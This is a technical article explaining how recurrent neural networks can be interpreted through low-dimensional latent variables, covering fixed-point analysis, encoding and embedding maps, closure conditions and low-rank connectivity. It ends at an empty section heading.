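# Interpreting recurrent neural networks through low-dimensional latent dynamics: encoding maps, embedding maps and their limits

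## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems

A recurrent neural network consists of simple units that feed back onto one another, so its activity at any moment depends on its earlier activity as well as on outside input. Engineers train such networks on tasks that unfold over time. Neuroscientists use them as models of brain circuits, in which case they call the units neurons. A typical research network has between a hundred and a few thousand units, and each connection has a weight. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the correct output, but does not reveal why those weights work.

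One way to explain a recurrent network is to describe it with K latent variables, far fewer than its N units, that summarise the network's state and follow their own equation of motion. An encoding map computes these variables from the units' activity, and an embedding map gives the drive that each unit receives from the latent variables and the input.

### Two forms of the network equation

Every unit has an input current x, the sum of everything arriving at it, and a firing rate r, its output. A nonlinear function φ links the two. The usual choice is tanh, an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, and a negative "rate" then just means activity below some baseline. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, worked with the current-based form, where x is the quantity that evolves in time:

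τ dx/dt = −x + W r + W_in u + b, with r = φ(x)

Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, used the rate-based form, where r evolves:

τ dr/dt = −r + φ(W r + W_in u + b)

Here x and r are lists of N numbers, one per unit. The entry W_ij of the N-by-N matrix W is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. The vector u holds the external inputs, W_in distributes them over the units, and b gives each unit a constant offset. The term with the minus sign is a leak that, on its own, makes activity decay by about 63% in one time constant τ.

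The rate follows the current instantly in the current-based network but lags behind φ(x) in the rate-based network, where the current is x = W r + W_in u + b. When the input is steady, multiplying the rate equation by W shows that the currents of a rate-based network obey the current-based equation exactly, so the two forms have matching resting states. This equivalence fails when the input changes, because a current-based unit smooths its input before the nonlinearity and a rate-based unit smooths it afterwards.

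### States, fixed points and attractors

*Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines a dynamical system as a set of variables together with the rules that determine how they change. The values of the variables at one moment are the system's state. For a network of 1,000 units, the state is a point in a state space with one axis per unit, and the point traces a path called a trajectory as the activity changes. When the input is constant, the network equation assigns a velocity to every point in the space.

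Most of the remaining terms apply even to a single rate-based unit that excites itself with weight w. With τ = 1 and no input, its equation is dr/dt = −r + tanh(w r). A fixed point is a state where the velocity dr/dt is zero. For w = 2 there are three, at r = 0 and r ≈ ±0.96. A unit that starts at 0.1 rises to about 0.96 and stays there, and one that starts at −0.1 falls to about −0.96. The outer two fixed points are therefore stable and the middle one is unstable.

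Linearisation gives the rate at which a small displacement δ from a fixed point r* grows or shrinks. Close to r*, a straight line approximates the curved function, so δ follows dδ/dt = λδ, where λ = −1 + w(1 − r*²). Displacements grow at r* = 0, where λ = 1, and shrink at the outer points, where λ is about −0.83. In a network of N units, the Jacobian replaces λ. It is the N-by-N matrix of derivatives of each unit's velocity with respect to each unit's activity. Each eigenvalue of the Jacobian corresponds to a pattern of activity that grows if the eigenvalue's real part is positive and decays if it is negative. If the imaginary part is non-zero, the state also rotates.

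Many unstable fixed points are saddle points, which repel the state in only some directions. Sussillo and Barak give a two-variable example, dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂, with stable points at (1, 1/2) and (−1, −1/2) and a saddle at the origin, where the eigenvalues are about 0.37 and −1.37. Nearby states approach the saddle along one direction and leave along the other, and the side they leave from determines which stable point they reach.

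A bifurcation is a qualitative change in this arrangement as a parameter varies. If w in the one-unit example drops below 1, the three fixed points merge into a single stable one at zero. A steady input can also cause a bifurcation. With w = 2 and an input u added inside the tanh, the stable state on the negative side disappears once u exceeds roughly 0.53. A pulse of +1 that lasts long enough will therefore move the unit from −0.96 to the positive side, where it remains after the pulse ends.

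Khona and Fiete define an attractor as the minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The simplest kind is a stable fixed point. A limit cycle is a closed loop of states that attracts nearby states, as in a network that settles into a steady oscillation whatever its starting point. A line attractor is a continuous line of fixed points. It arises, for example, in a network of linear units where feedback exactly cancels the leak along one direction of state space while activity in every other direction decays. The position along the line can then store a graded quantity, and any input along that direction adds to the stored value, so the network integrates its input over time. The cancellation has to be very precise. With feedback of 0.99 instead of 1, the stored value decays with a time constant of 100τ, and with feedback of 1.01 it grows without limit. Trained networks,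 like brains, can presumably only approximate a line attractor.

### Dimension, rank and tuning

A state space with 1,000 axes is impossible to look at, so the first step in most analyses is principal component analysis. The method takes the activity of all units at many moments, finds the direction in state space along which it varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most of the remaining variance, and so on. The linear dimension of the activity is the number of such directions needed to account for a chosen share of the variance. A common threshold is 80%, according to Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, though the choice varies between studies. (Their usual name for the quantity is "embedding dimensionality", which has nothing directly to do with the embedding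 map above.)

The linear dimension can be much larger than the number of underlying variables. Jazayeri and Ostojic illustrate this with a ring. Its intrinsic dimension is one, because a single angle locates any point on it, but a flat ring spans two linear dimensions and a warped ring three or more. They also cite recordings from head-direction cells in mice, neurons whose firing depends on which way the animal faces. The population activity of these cells formed a ring so twisted that its linear dimension was far above one.

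Rank here refers to the weight matrix W, not the activity. It is the largest number of columns of W that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A rank-one matrix has entries W_ij = m_i n_j, so 2,000 numbers determine all one million weights of a 1,000-unit network. The standard way to build a network with known latent variables is to give it low-rank weights.

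The traditional description of a single unit is its tuning curve, f(θ) = E[r | θ], which gives the unit's average activity r as a function of some variable θ. The variable may be a property of a stimulus, such as the orientation of an edge, or something internal to the task. A unit has mixed selectivity if it responds to several variables at once. Their effects can simply add, so that a change in one variable has the same effect on the unit's activity whatever the values of the others, or they can combine nonlinearly, as when a unit responds to a colour only in combination with a particular instruction.

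Tuning curves are useful summaries, but Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, warn against treating them as computational mechanisms, since a neuron's activity also depends on the rest of the network and on what happened earlier. They also point out that different sets of tuning curves can give a population response of identical shape. For example, if two units have rates cos θ and sin θ, the state traces a circle as θ goes from 0° to 360°. If the rates are instead cos(θ + 30°) and sin(θ + 30°), each unit prefers a different angle, but the circle and the distances between the responses to any two angles are unchanged. The shape of the population response is therefore not enough to recover the tuning of either unit.

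### The flip-flop task and the search for fixed points

A standard test case is the flip-flop task. The network has several input channels, each silent except for brief pulses of +1 or −1 at random times, and one output per channel. Each output must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own channel and ignore pulses on the others, so each channel stores one bit of memory. Since the bits are independent, K channels require 2^K stable states. The self-exciting unit described earlier is a one-bit flip-flop. Dinc and colleagues trained a network on the two-bit version and found four stable fixed points in the plane of its two latent variables. An added input on the first channel caused a bifurcation that removed two of them.

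Before Sussillo and Barak's work, researchers mostly treated trained recurrent networks as black boxes. Running a network until it settles will reveal its stable fixed points but not its saddles, because the state moves away from a saddle. Sussillo and Barak's solution was to stop following the dynamics and search for places where the dynamics are slow. Writing F(x) for the velocity of the state at x, they defined

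q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

The function q is half the squared speed of the network's state. It is zero only at fixed points, whatever their type, so a standard optimisation routine that minimises q can find saddles as easily as stable points. Each run finds only a nearby minimum, so they ran the routine many times, starting from states that the network visited while doing its task. They then linearised the dynamics around each point they found.

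Sussillo and Barak's main demonstration used a 1,000-unit network trained on the three-bit flip-flop task. A search from 600 starting states found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were stable and corresponded to the eight memories. Two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. The other 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, lying between pairs of memories. To check that the saddles mattered, Sussillo and Barak picked one transition between memories and varied the size of the input pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the trajectory passed closer to the saddle, until the pulse was large enough to move the network to the other memory. Nobody had designed this arrangement, and it had some redundancy, since some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them.

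The same approach worked when the activity of interest was far from any fixed point. A 200-unit network learned to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, each specified by a constant input. Each input gave rise to a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, with two unstable directions, and the imaginary part of the corresponding eigenvalues closely matched the target frequency. A third network, of 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses it had received, which requires a memory for two graded values. The search found a two-dimensional sheet of points, only two of them true fixed points, where the state moved slowly enough to be effectively stationary over the tens of seconds the task lasted. This sheet is an approximate plane attractor, the two-dimensional counterpart of a line attractor.

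These tasks were deliberately simple, and Sussillo and Barak left open whether the technique would help with harder ones. A list of fixed points is also an incomplete model, because it describes the dynamics only near certain states under certain inputs. The analyst has to work out what happens in between.

### Context-dependent choice in prefrontal cortex

The best-known early application was in neuroscience. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, trained two monkeys to watch moving coloured dots and report, with an eye movement, either the prevailing direction of motion or the prevailing colour. A cue on each trial indicated which to report. They recorded neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a part of prefrontal cortex involved in choosing eye movements. Single neurons were hard to interpret because their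 firing typically depended on some mixture of the coming choice, the motion, the colour and the context, and the neurons did not fall into distinct types.

The population was more orderly. Mante and colleagues combined 388 single-unit and 1,014 multi-unit recordings, kept the first 12 principal components, and used regression to find four axes in state space, one each for choice, motion, colour and context. As evidence accumulated, the state moved gradually along the choice axis. Motion and colour pushed it sideways, off that axis, and they did so at not much less than full strength even when they were irrelevant. This is awkward for the widely held view that the brain filters out irrelevant input before it reaches prefrontal cortex. (The colour signals in one of the monkeys were too ambiguous to settle the matter.)

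To find a candidate mechanism for how the irrelevant input could get in without affecting the choice, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on an equivalent task and examined its fixed points. In each context these formed an approximate line attractor, with a stable point at either end for the two choices. Linearising around any point on the line gave one eigenvalue close to zero and others with strongly negative real parts. The vector ρ points along the line, and the vector s, which they called the selection vector, determines how far along the line a disturbance eventually moves the state. After a brief input pulse p, everything decays except a shift along ρ of size s·p (with the vectors scaled so that s·ρ = 1). Changing the context left the direction of the line roughly the same but turned s, so that s·p was large for the relevant input and close to zero for the irrelevant one.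 An irrelevant pulse could still push the state some way along the line at first, but the network's relaxation then undid the movement.

Both vectors are properties of the network as a whole, which partly explains why studying neurons one at a time had not revealed them. It is less certain whether the monkeys' brains use the same mechanism. In the trained network, the motion and colour signals persisted for as long as the stimulus, but in the recordings they faded earlier. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear dynamical models directly to prefrontal recordings and found two mechanisms that performed equally well. Context changes the recurrent dynamics in the first and subtly alters the inputs in the second. The second is closer to the idea that the 2013 study seemed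 to have ruled out.

Population-level analysis of this kind is now common. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (Kong, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of methods, most of which assume that K latent variables drive the activity of N neurons. Part of the appeal is that the analysis works "even when single-neuron responses are not directly interpretable" (*Data-driven reduced modeling of neural dynamics*). But it doesn't make those responses any easier to interpret. A few variables might predict everything a network does on a task without showing why a given unit fires when it does, or whether the network would behave differently without that unit. We therefore need to ask how much a description by a few variables explains about a single unit, as well as about the whole network.

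## How the encoding and embedding maps are defined

To work out what latent variables explain about a unit, we need a precise definition of how the two are related. Dinc and colleagues give one for networks in which the firing rates r evolve. With κ for the K latent variables, enc for the encoding map and emb for the embedding map, it reads:

κ = enc(r)

τ dr/dt = −r + emb(κ, u)

Each unit's rate therefore moves towards a target, and the activity of the network affects that target only through K numbers. (The terms can confuse, since many neuroscientists use "encoding" for the opposite direction, from a stimulus to neural activity.)

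The definition also requires the latent variables to form a dynamical system of their own. By the chain rule,

dκ/dt = (1/τ) D(r) [−r + emb(κ, u)]

where D(r) is the K-by-N matrix of derivatives of the latent variables with respect to the rates. The rates appear on the right both in D(r) and in the leak term −r. The latent dynamics are closed if these dependences combine into some function g(κ, u), with no other trace of r. One way to check is to compare two network states that have different rates but the same κ. If κ then changes at different speeds, knowing κ and the input is not enough to predict what κ will do next.

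The same problem arises in chemistry and probability theory, where it is called exact lumpability. Horstmeyer and Atay (2016), in *Characterization of Exact Lumpability for Vector Fields on Smooth Manifolds*, trace it to work on Markov chains in the 1960s. They prove that exact lumpability holds if and only if running the full system for some time and then computing κ always gives the same answer as computing κ first and then running the reduced system for the same time.

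Closure alone is too weak a requirement, because an encoding map that returns the same constant for every state satisfies it, with dκ/dt = 0, without explaining anything about the network. Dinc and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that κ can be made to closely approximate any K-dimensional dynamical system by adjusting the network's weights. They call a set of latent variables that meets both conditions a latent processing unit.

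### Why the embedding map sets a rate of change

Many methods for finding latent variables rely on an autoencoder, a pair of functions of which one compresses the activity to K numbers and the other, the decoder, reconstructs the activity from them:

κ = enc(r), r = dec(κ)

This embedding is static, because each value of κ corresponds to exactly one pattern of activity. Differentiating r = dec(enc(r)) with respect to time gives an equation with dr/dt on both sides, and every motion along the decoder's surface satisfies it. The autoencoder's fit also doesn't depend on the order in which the activity was recorded. If the activity lies on a ring, for example, an autoencoder can learn to describe it by an angle, but it would learn the same angle whether the state moved clockwise, anticlockwise or not at all.

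An analyst can fit a law of motion dκ/dt = g(κ) afterwards. Dinc and colleagues show that the result is a special case of their definition, with the embedding map emb(κ) = dec(κ) + τ D_dec g(κ), where D_dec is the matrix of derivatives of the decoder. Substituting this map and r = dec(κ) into the rate equation cancels the leak and leaves dr/dt = D_dec g(κ), which is the motion the fitted law implies.

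However, that match holds only for states on the decoder's surface, and a static decoder does not describe any others. With a dynamical embedding, many patterns of activity can share one κ, and the equation for dr/dt applies to all of them, so it predicts what will happen after an experimenter pushes the activity to a state it would not normally reach.

### Linear and nonlinear maps

Either map can be linear or nonlinear, and the four combinations have very different properties.

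If both are linear, κ = Er and the embedding is Mκ. Multiplying the rate equation by E gives

τ dκ/dt = (EM − I) κ

where I is the identity matrix. The latent dynamics close, but they can only decay, oscillate or blow up (or stand still, if an eigenvalue happens to be exactly zero). A flip-flop is out of reach. In a linear system, if two values of κ are fixed points, so is every point on the straight line between them, and there can be no separate stable states. Linear models are still popular for describing recordings. *Probing the relationship between linear dynamical systems and low-rank recurrent neural network models* (2021) compares low-rank linear networks with the latent linear dynamical systems that neuroscientists often fit to data, and finds that the networks are a subset of those systems. In the other direction, a low-rank linear network can approximate the activity that such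 a system generates, and the approximation becomes exact when neurons greatly outnumber latent variables.

The combination that matters most is linear encoding with nonlinear embedding. Multiplying the rate equation by E again gives

τ E dr/dt = −E r + E emb(κ, u)

τ dκ/dt = −κ + E emb(κ, u)

The second line uses two facts. The entries of E are constants, so E dr/dt is the same thing as dκ/dt. And all units have the same time constant, so the leak on N rates turns into an identical leak on K latent variables. Nothing on the right now depends on individual rates, whatever the embedding map is. In a rate-based network with weights W = ME, the embedding map is φ(Mκ + W_in u + b), and the latent equation becomes

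τ dκ/dt = −κ + E φ(Mκ + W_in u + b)

This is exact for any number of units and leaves a lot of freedom in how each unit responds. Dinc and colleagues use that freedom to define a broader class of networks, in which two units can have several kinds of connection and each unit combines the resulting currents in its own nonlinear way, much as the branches of a real neuron might. The latent dynamics still form a closed system as long as each kind of connection has low-rank weights.

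Nonlinear encoding is harder because D(r) changes with the state. With a linear embedding, the latent equation is τ dκ/dt = D(r)[−r + Mκ], and Dinc and colleagues did not know whether any nonlinear encoding would make these dynamics closed. Some do, in a rather trivial way. Let s = n·r be a weighted sum of the rates, and let κ = tanh(s) with embedding mκ. Then τ ds/dt = −s + (n·m)κ, and since κ determines s, the dynamics of κ are closed. This is equivalent to a linear encoding with s as the latent variable and m tanh(s) as a nonlinear embedding. For encodings that do not reduce to weighted sums, there seems to be no general rule for when the dynamics close. A low-rank current-based network also has this form if κ = Eφ(x), but the dynamics of that κ generally do not close, so researchers define its latent variables differently. A linear embedding also restricts the activity to a flat space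 of at most K dimensions once transients have died away.

When both maps are nonlinear, closure again depends on the particular pair. *Minimization of Dynamical Systems over Monoids* (2022) gives examples of nonlinear maps that close, including one that reduces three variables to the first variable and the product of the other two. A product can close, for example, when two units only leak, with dr₁/dt = −r₁ and dr₂/dt = −r₂. Their product p = r₁r₂ obeys dp/dt = −2p, whatever the individual values of r₁ and r₂. This closure depends on a special feature of the equations, whereas linear encoding closes with every embedding map.

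### A four-unit example

A very small network shows the reduction in full. It has four rate-based tanh units, time constant 1 and no input. Its embedding weights are m = (2, 2, −2, 2), its encoding weights are n = (2, 2, −2, 0), and its single latent variable is

κ = (1/4) Σ n_i r_i = (r₁ + r₂ − r₃)/2

The connection from unit j to unit i has weight m_i n_j/4, so every weight in the network is 1, −1 or 0. Unit 4 receives the same drive as units 1 and 2 but contributes nothing to κ. The latent equation is

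dκ/dt = −κ + (1/4) [2 tanh(2κ) + 2 tanh(2κ) − 2 tanh(−2κ) + 0]

Since tanh(−2κ) = −tanh(2κ), the three non-zero terms add up, and

dκ/dt = −κ + 1.5 tanh(2κ)

The right-hand side is zero at κ = 0 and at κ ≈ ±1.49. Its slope is −1 + 3(1 − tanh²(2κ)), which equals 2 at the origin and about −0.97 at the other two points, so the origin is unstable and the other two are stable. The network is therefore a one-bit memory. At the positive stable point, its rates are about 0.995, 0.995, −0.995 and 0.995. Without the tanh, the equation would be dκ/dt = 2κ, and the activity would grow without limit.

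We can check closure directly by comparing state A, with rates (0.2, 0, 0, 0), and state B, with rates (0, 0, −0.2, 0.9), which both have κ = 0.1. Unit 1 has a velocity of −0.003 in A and 0.197 in B, and the velocities of units 3 and 4 also differ. But the sum of the velocities, weighted by the encoding weights, is 0.196 in both states, so κ rises at the same rate. κ will be the same at every later moment whether the network starts from A or B.

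### Where closure breaks

The derivation required all units to share a time constant, but real neurons do not. Suppose unit 1 in the example is ten times slower than the rest. Then κ rises at 0.197 in state A but at 0.107 in state B, so κ alone no longer determines its rate of change.

A general criterion explains why. *Lumping of reaction networks* (2026) recounts Li and Rabitz's result that a linear encoding closes only if its kernel is invariant under the Jacobian at every state. The kernel consists of all changes in activity that leave κ as it is, so the criterion means that such a change must never develop into one that alters κ. In a low-rank network with a common time constant, such a change shrinks but keeps its direction. With unequal time constants, some units return to normal sooner than others, so the change rotates as it shrinks and part of it shows up in κ.

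The damage is often repairable, at the price of more latent variables. In the example we can split κ into the slow unit's share, κ_s = r₁/2, and the share of the fast units, κ_f = (r₂ − r₃)/2. These obey

10 dκ_s/dt = −κ_s + 0.5 tanh(2(κ_s + κ_f))

dκ_f/dt = −κ_f + tanh(2(κ_s + κ_f))

which is a closed system again, with two variables instead of one and the same fixed points as before. A network with one latent variable and p different time constants needs at most p variables after this repair. If every neuron has its own time constant, as in a brain, the exact version is useless, and one has to hope that neurons with similar time constants can share a variable without much error. A slow unit 4, incidentally, would have caused no trouble, because its encoding weight is zero.

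Weights that are not exactly low-rank cause a similar problem. We can write W = ME + R, where ME is the low-rank part and R is the remainder. Each unit then receives an extra current from R r, which depends on individual rates. If we add a connection of weight 0.1 from unit 4 to unit 1, κ still rises at 0.196 in state A, but it rises at 0.238 in state B, where unit 4 is active. Unit 4 now influences the latent variable even though its encoding weight is zero.

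How serious this is depends on the size of R. In *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems*, Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022) studied this using singular values, which measure the sizes of the rank-one pieces that make up a matrix. Keeping the K largest pieces gives the best rank-K approximation. They proved that recurrent networks have an exact reduction when the weights are low-rank, and they linked the error in other cases to the singular values left out. They also examined 679 real networks, including a fruit fly's brain wiring with 21,733 nodes. The singular values usually fell quickly. The stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, was generally below 10% of the number of nodes, although the ordinary rank was often close to the number of nodes.

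This is only moderately encouraging, because ten per cent of a thousand units would still be a hundred latent variables, and a single large singular value can keep the stable rank low while many small ones remain. However, according to *Lumping of reaction networks*, if the closure condition fails by an amount ε, the error in the reduced variables over any fixed, finite time is at most proportional to ε. The constant of proportionality can be large, especially if the state passes near a saddle or another unstable point. In the four-unit example, a small error near κ = 0 could determine which of the two memories the network ends up in.

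### Which dynamics the latent variables can follow

A closed equation would be of limited use if it could only describe a few kinds of behaviour. Dinc and colleagues prove that rate-based networks with linear encoding do not have this limitation. Suppose we want the latent variables to obey dκ/dt = g(κ, u) for some g of our choice. Comparing this with the latent equation shows what the weights have to achieve:

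E φ(Mκ + W_in u + b) ≈ κ + τ g(κ, u)

The left-hand side has the form of a feedforward network with one hidden layer. Each of the N hidden units applies φ to a weighted sum of the latent variables and the input, and E combines the results. A classical theorem shows that such a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like, if φ is not a polynomial and there are enough hidden units. The recurrent units act as the hidden layer, so a recurrent network of rank K can approximate any K-dimensional system as N grows without bound.

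The constant offsets b are important because, without them or any input, the sum E tanh(Mκ) changes sign whenever κ does, so every fixed point has a mirror image. The four-unit example has no offsets, and its fixed points at ±1.49 are such a pair. Adding more units would not remove this symmetry.

Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, had earlier proved a similar theorem for current-based networks whose units fall into several populations, each with its own distribution of weights. They point out that the theorem does not give the number of populations needed for a task or a way to find the weights. For units with a bounded, monotonic φ, they also extend the theorem beyond a bounded region, but only for target systems that reduce to a plain leak far from the origin. This restriction makes sense because once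 all the units saturate, their combined drive stops growing and the leak dominates.

One can also set the weights without training by using the neural engineering framework, an older method for making a population of neurons represent chosen variables. *Mapping low-dimensional dynamics to high-dimensional neural activity* (Barak and Romani, 2020) solves this framework analytically for a ring of neurons that represents an angle. *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes low-rank networks trained to produce latent dynamics that include randomness. The training matches both the average velocity of the latent variables and the noise around it. One example is a noisy van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of self-sustained oscillation.

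The universality theorem concerns the velocity of κ, and a small error in velocity can completely change the long-run behaviour. For example, an approximate line attractor may break up into a few isolated fixed points. Universality also makes almost any low-dimensional behaviour compatible with the framework, so the framework by itself makes few predictions about which dynamics a trained network will use.

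### Reading nonlinear outputs with a weighted sum

The simplest way for the rest of a network or brain to use the latent variables is a linear readout, in which a downstream unit takes a weighted sum of the rates. But the required output may be a nonlinear function of κ. Suppose a network stores two bits in κ₁ and κ₂, each near +1 or −1, and must output whether they match. The product κ₁κ₂ gives the answer, which can't be computed as a weighted sum of κ₁ and κ₂.

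Dinc and colleagues solve this by making the output another latent variable. If o = ψ(κ) for a differentiable function ψ, the chain rule gives

do/dt = ∇ψ(κ) · g(κ, u)

where ∇ψ is the list of derivatives of ψ. The right-hand side depends only on κ and u, so κ and o together form a closed system with K + 1 variables. By the universal approximation theorem, a large enough network can follow this larger system, and because its encoding is linear, a weighted sum of the rates gives o directly. Repeating the step for B outputs gives K + B latent variables. In the two-bit example, the third variable would obey do/dt = κ₂ dκ₁/dt + κ₁ dκ₂/dt.

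Taken literally, the equation tracks only changes in ψ(κ), so nothing corrects o if it starts slightly wrong or drifts because the approximation is imperfect. Adding a term −c(o − ψ(κ)), with c positive, would pull o back to ψ(κ) while keeping the system closed.

Using a weighted sum of rates, y = w·r, is more direct and avoids the problem. In a rate-based network, any such sum obeys τ dy/dt = −y + w·emb(κ, u), so it follows a function of κ and the input with a lag of about τ. If the units respond to κ in sufficiently varied ways, w can be chosen to approximate almost any function. The four-unit network lacks this variety because every unit responds with plus or minus tanh(2κ).

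The theorem is about what a network could do, and does not guarantee that a particular trained network or brain area already makes a given output available to a linear readout. Building the larger system may require changing all of the weights and the responses of individual units.

Dinc and colleagues tested whether linear readouts suffice in practice by reanalysing recordings from six mice that had to lick or refrain from licking depending on what they saw. The data covered up to eight areas of the cortex, 21,570 neurons and 7,778 correct trials. Linear decoders identified the type of trial about as well as nonlinear ones, and slightly better when both used only three dimensions of activity. Accuracy stopped improving at ten dimensions or fewer. These results are consistent with the theorem, but the test was fairly weak because the decoders only had to distinguish two types of trial. The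 researchers had also first reduced the data with a linear method that selects directions related to the type of trial, which may have discarded nonlinear information. Successful decoding also doesn't show that other brain areas read the signal in the same way.

### What finite size costs

Both theorems hold in the limit of infinitely many units. The cost of having fewer is greatest when the latent variables have to be slow. A neuron's activity changes over milliseconds, but an animal may take seconds to make a decision. For κ to evolve with a time constant τ_κ much longer than τ, the feedback has to cancel the leak almost perfectly:

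E φ(Mκ + W_in u + b) ≈ κ + (τ/τ_κ) [g(κ, u) − κ]

Here g describes the desired dynamics on the slow time scale, τ_κ dκ/dt = −κ + g(κ, u). The term containing g performs the computation, but in the feedback it is scaled by τ/τ_κ. With τ = 1 ms and τ_κ = 1 s, this factor is one thousandth, so even a tiny error in the feedback can outweigh the term.

Dinc and colleagues tested this on a one-bit memory. Training very large networks was impractical because even 5,000 units required much lower learning rates. But in trained 100-unit networks, the encoding and embedding weights looked like random draws from a distribution with a positive correlation between the two. So the team built large networks by drawing pairs of weights from a Gaussian distribution, chosen so that an infinite network would have exactly the right dynamics. With units of time constant 1 ms, about a thousand were enough for latent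 variables nearly as fast as the units themselves. For time scales of seconds, results with a thousand units varied wildly from one draw to the next, and about a million units were needed.

A short calculation accounts for this. Near κ = 0, the latent variable grows at the rate (C − 1)/τ, where C is the average of n_i m_i over the units. Slow growth requires C to be only just above 1, but an average over N random draws has an error of order 1/√N. If ρ is the correlation between encoding and embedding weights and τ_κ is now the time constant of growth in the infinite network, the relative error in the growth rate is

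((τ_κ + τ)/τ) × (√(1 + ρ²)/ρ) × 1/√N

For slow variables, doubling the time scale therefore requires four times as many units for the same accuracy.

The formula also helps to interpret the figure of a million units. The weights in the slow simulations had a correlation of 0.7, and their variances imply a growth time constant of roughly a tenth of a second, so the time scale of seconds presumably refers to the whole approach to a stable state. With a thousand units, the relative error in the growth rate is around 500%, which is enough to make the rate negative in many draws. When that happens, κ starts near zero and decays instead of moving towards one of the memories. With a million units, the error is around 16%. A growth time constant of one second would require about a hundred million units for the same accuracy.

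These numbers apply to weights drawn at random, and a network with precisely adjusted weights can be far smaller. The single self-exciting unit described earlier has a growth time constant of 100 when its weight w is 1.01, but only if w varies by less than one per cent. A large population can be just as slow with imprecise individual weights, because their errors average out. This may be one reason animals use so many neurons for decisions that a small artificial network can also make, though the simulations don't show that brains set their weights in a similar way.

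## How low-rank weights produce the latent variables

The exact latent equation of the previous section applies to rate-based networks, but research on low-rank networks began with the current-based form. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, analysed networks whose weights are the sum of a low-rank part and a random part. They had noticed that several older methods for building networks effectively add low-rank weights. A Hopfield network, a classic model of memory, has one rank-one term for each stored pattern. Feeding a network's output back into it also adds a rank-one matrix to the weights, because the output is a weighted sum of rates that returns to every unit. Beiran and colleagues, in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, later dropped the random part and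 derived the equation of motion of the latent variables.

### The latent equation for input currents

Take a rank-one network with weights W_ij = m_i n_j/N. The recurrent current into unit i is

(1/N) Σ_j m_i n_j φ(x_j) = m_i × (1/N) Σ_j n_j φ(x_j)

The second factor is the same for every unit. Whatever the units are doing, the recurrent currents therefore form a multiple of the vector m. With K latent variables they form a combination of the K columns of M, so recurrence can push the state in only K directions. External input can push it only along the columns of W_in, and in all other directions there is nothing but the leak. This suggests splitting the currents into

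x = Mκ + W_in v + b + x_⊥

where v is a smoothed copy of the input u, and x_⊥ is whatever remains. Substituting this into the current-based equation and matching the terms gives

τ dκ/dt = −κ + E φ(Mκ + W_in v + b + x_⊥)

τ dv/dt = −v + u

τ dx_⊥/dt = −x_⊥

The remainder decays exponentially, with less than 1% left after five time constants. From then on, the first line is the latent equation of the rate-based network with v in place of u.

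Until then, the dynamics of κ are not closed. In this network, κ is a coordinate of the currents, and for a single latent variable without input or offsets it equals m·x/|m|². The embedding weights m thus determine the present value of κ, while the encoding weights n determine how it changes. With the weights of the four-unit example in a current-based network, κ = (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + x₄)/8. The currents (0.8, 0, 0, 0) and (−0.2, 0, 0, 1) both give κ = 0.1, but κ initially rises at a rate of 0.232 from the first state and falls at 0.199 from the second. The network ends up in opposite memories, at κ = 1.49 and κ = −1.49, because unit 4 contributes to κ but does not influence any unit. A remainder that lasts only a few time constants can therefore determine which memory the network reaches.

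If the network starts with x_⊥ = 0, such states arise only when something other than its usual input perturbs it, such as an experimenter's stimulation or noise. Dinc and colleagues still consider it an advantage that the rate-based form's latent dynamics close without any restriction on the activity.

### From individual weights to overlaps

The sum (1/N) Σ n_i φ(m_i κ) is an average over units, so in a large network it approaches the expected value for a unit picked at random. That value depends only on the distribution of the weights. Suppose each pair (m_i, n_i) comes from a two-variable Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and let σ be the overlap of the two vectors, which is the average of m_i n_i (C in the previous section). We can split n_i into a part proportional to m_i and a part independent of it. The independent part averages out. Integrating the other part by parts leaves

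(1/N) Σ n_i φ(m_i κ) → σ G(κ) κ

where G(κ) is the average gain, meaning the average slope of φ at the units' present currents. For tanh, a unit's gain is 1 when its current is zero and approaches 0 as it saturates. The latent equation becomes

τ dκ/dt = −κ + σ G(κ) κ

In a network of 1,000 units, two numbers replace the 2,000 encoding and embedding weights. They are the overlap σ between the two sets of weights and the spread of the embedding weights. This spread determines how quickly the gain drops as κ grows, while the spread of the encoding weights affects only the random errors of a finite network. With K latent variables, σ becomes a K-by-K matrix that holds the overlap of every encoding vector with every embedding vector. Beiran and colleagues describe the result as an effective circuit, in which the latent variables act on one another through overlaps multiplied by gains. Weights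 with a non-zero average add a term that depends on the average rate.

The rank-one equation has a fixed point at κ = 0, and others wherever σG(κ) = 1. Since the average gain G never exceeds 1, the others exist only if the overlap σ is greater than 1, as in the four-unit example, where it is 3. Then κ moves away from 0 until enough units have saturated to bring σG down to 1. For example, if σ = 2 and the embedding weights have a variance of 1, G falls to one half at κ ≈ ±1.34. These two states are stable, so the network can store one bit.

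External input also enters through its overlap with n. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic compared several arrangements of m, n and the input. If m and n are orthogonal, the network has no sustained activity of its own, but an input that overlaps with n still produces activity along m. If the overlap of m and n exceeds 1, a strong enough input along n eliminates one of the two stable states, so the network reliably settles into the other. An input orthogonal to n passes through without engaging the recurrent weights. The encoding weights n therefore determine which inputs drive the recurrent response, and the embedding weights m determine its pattern.

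### Adding random weights

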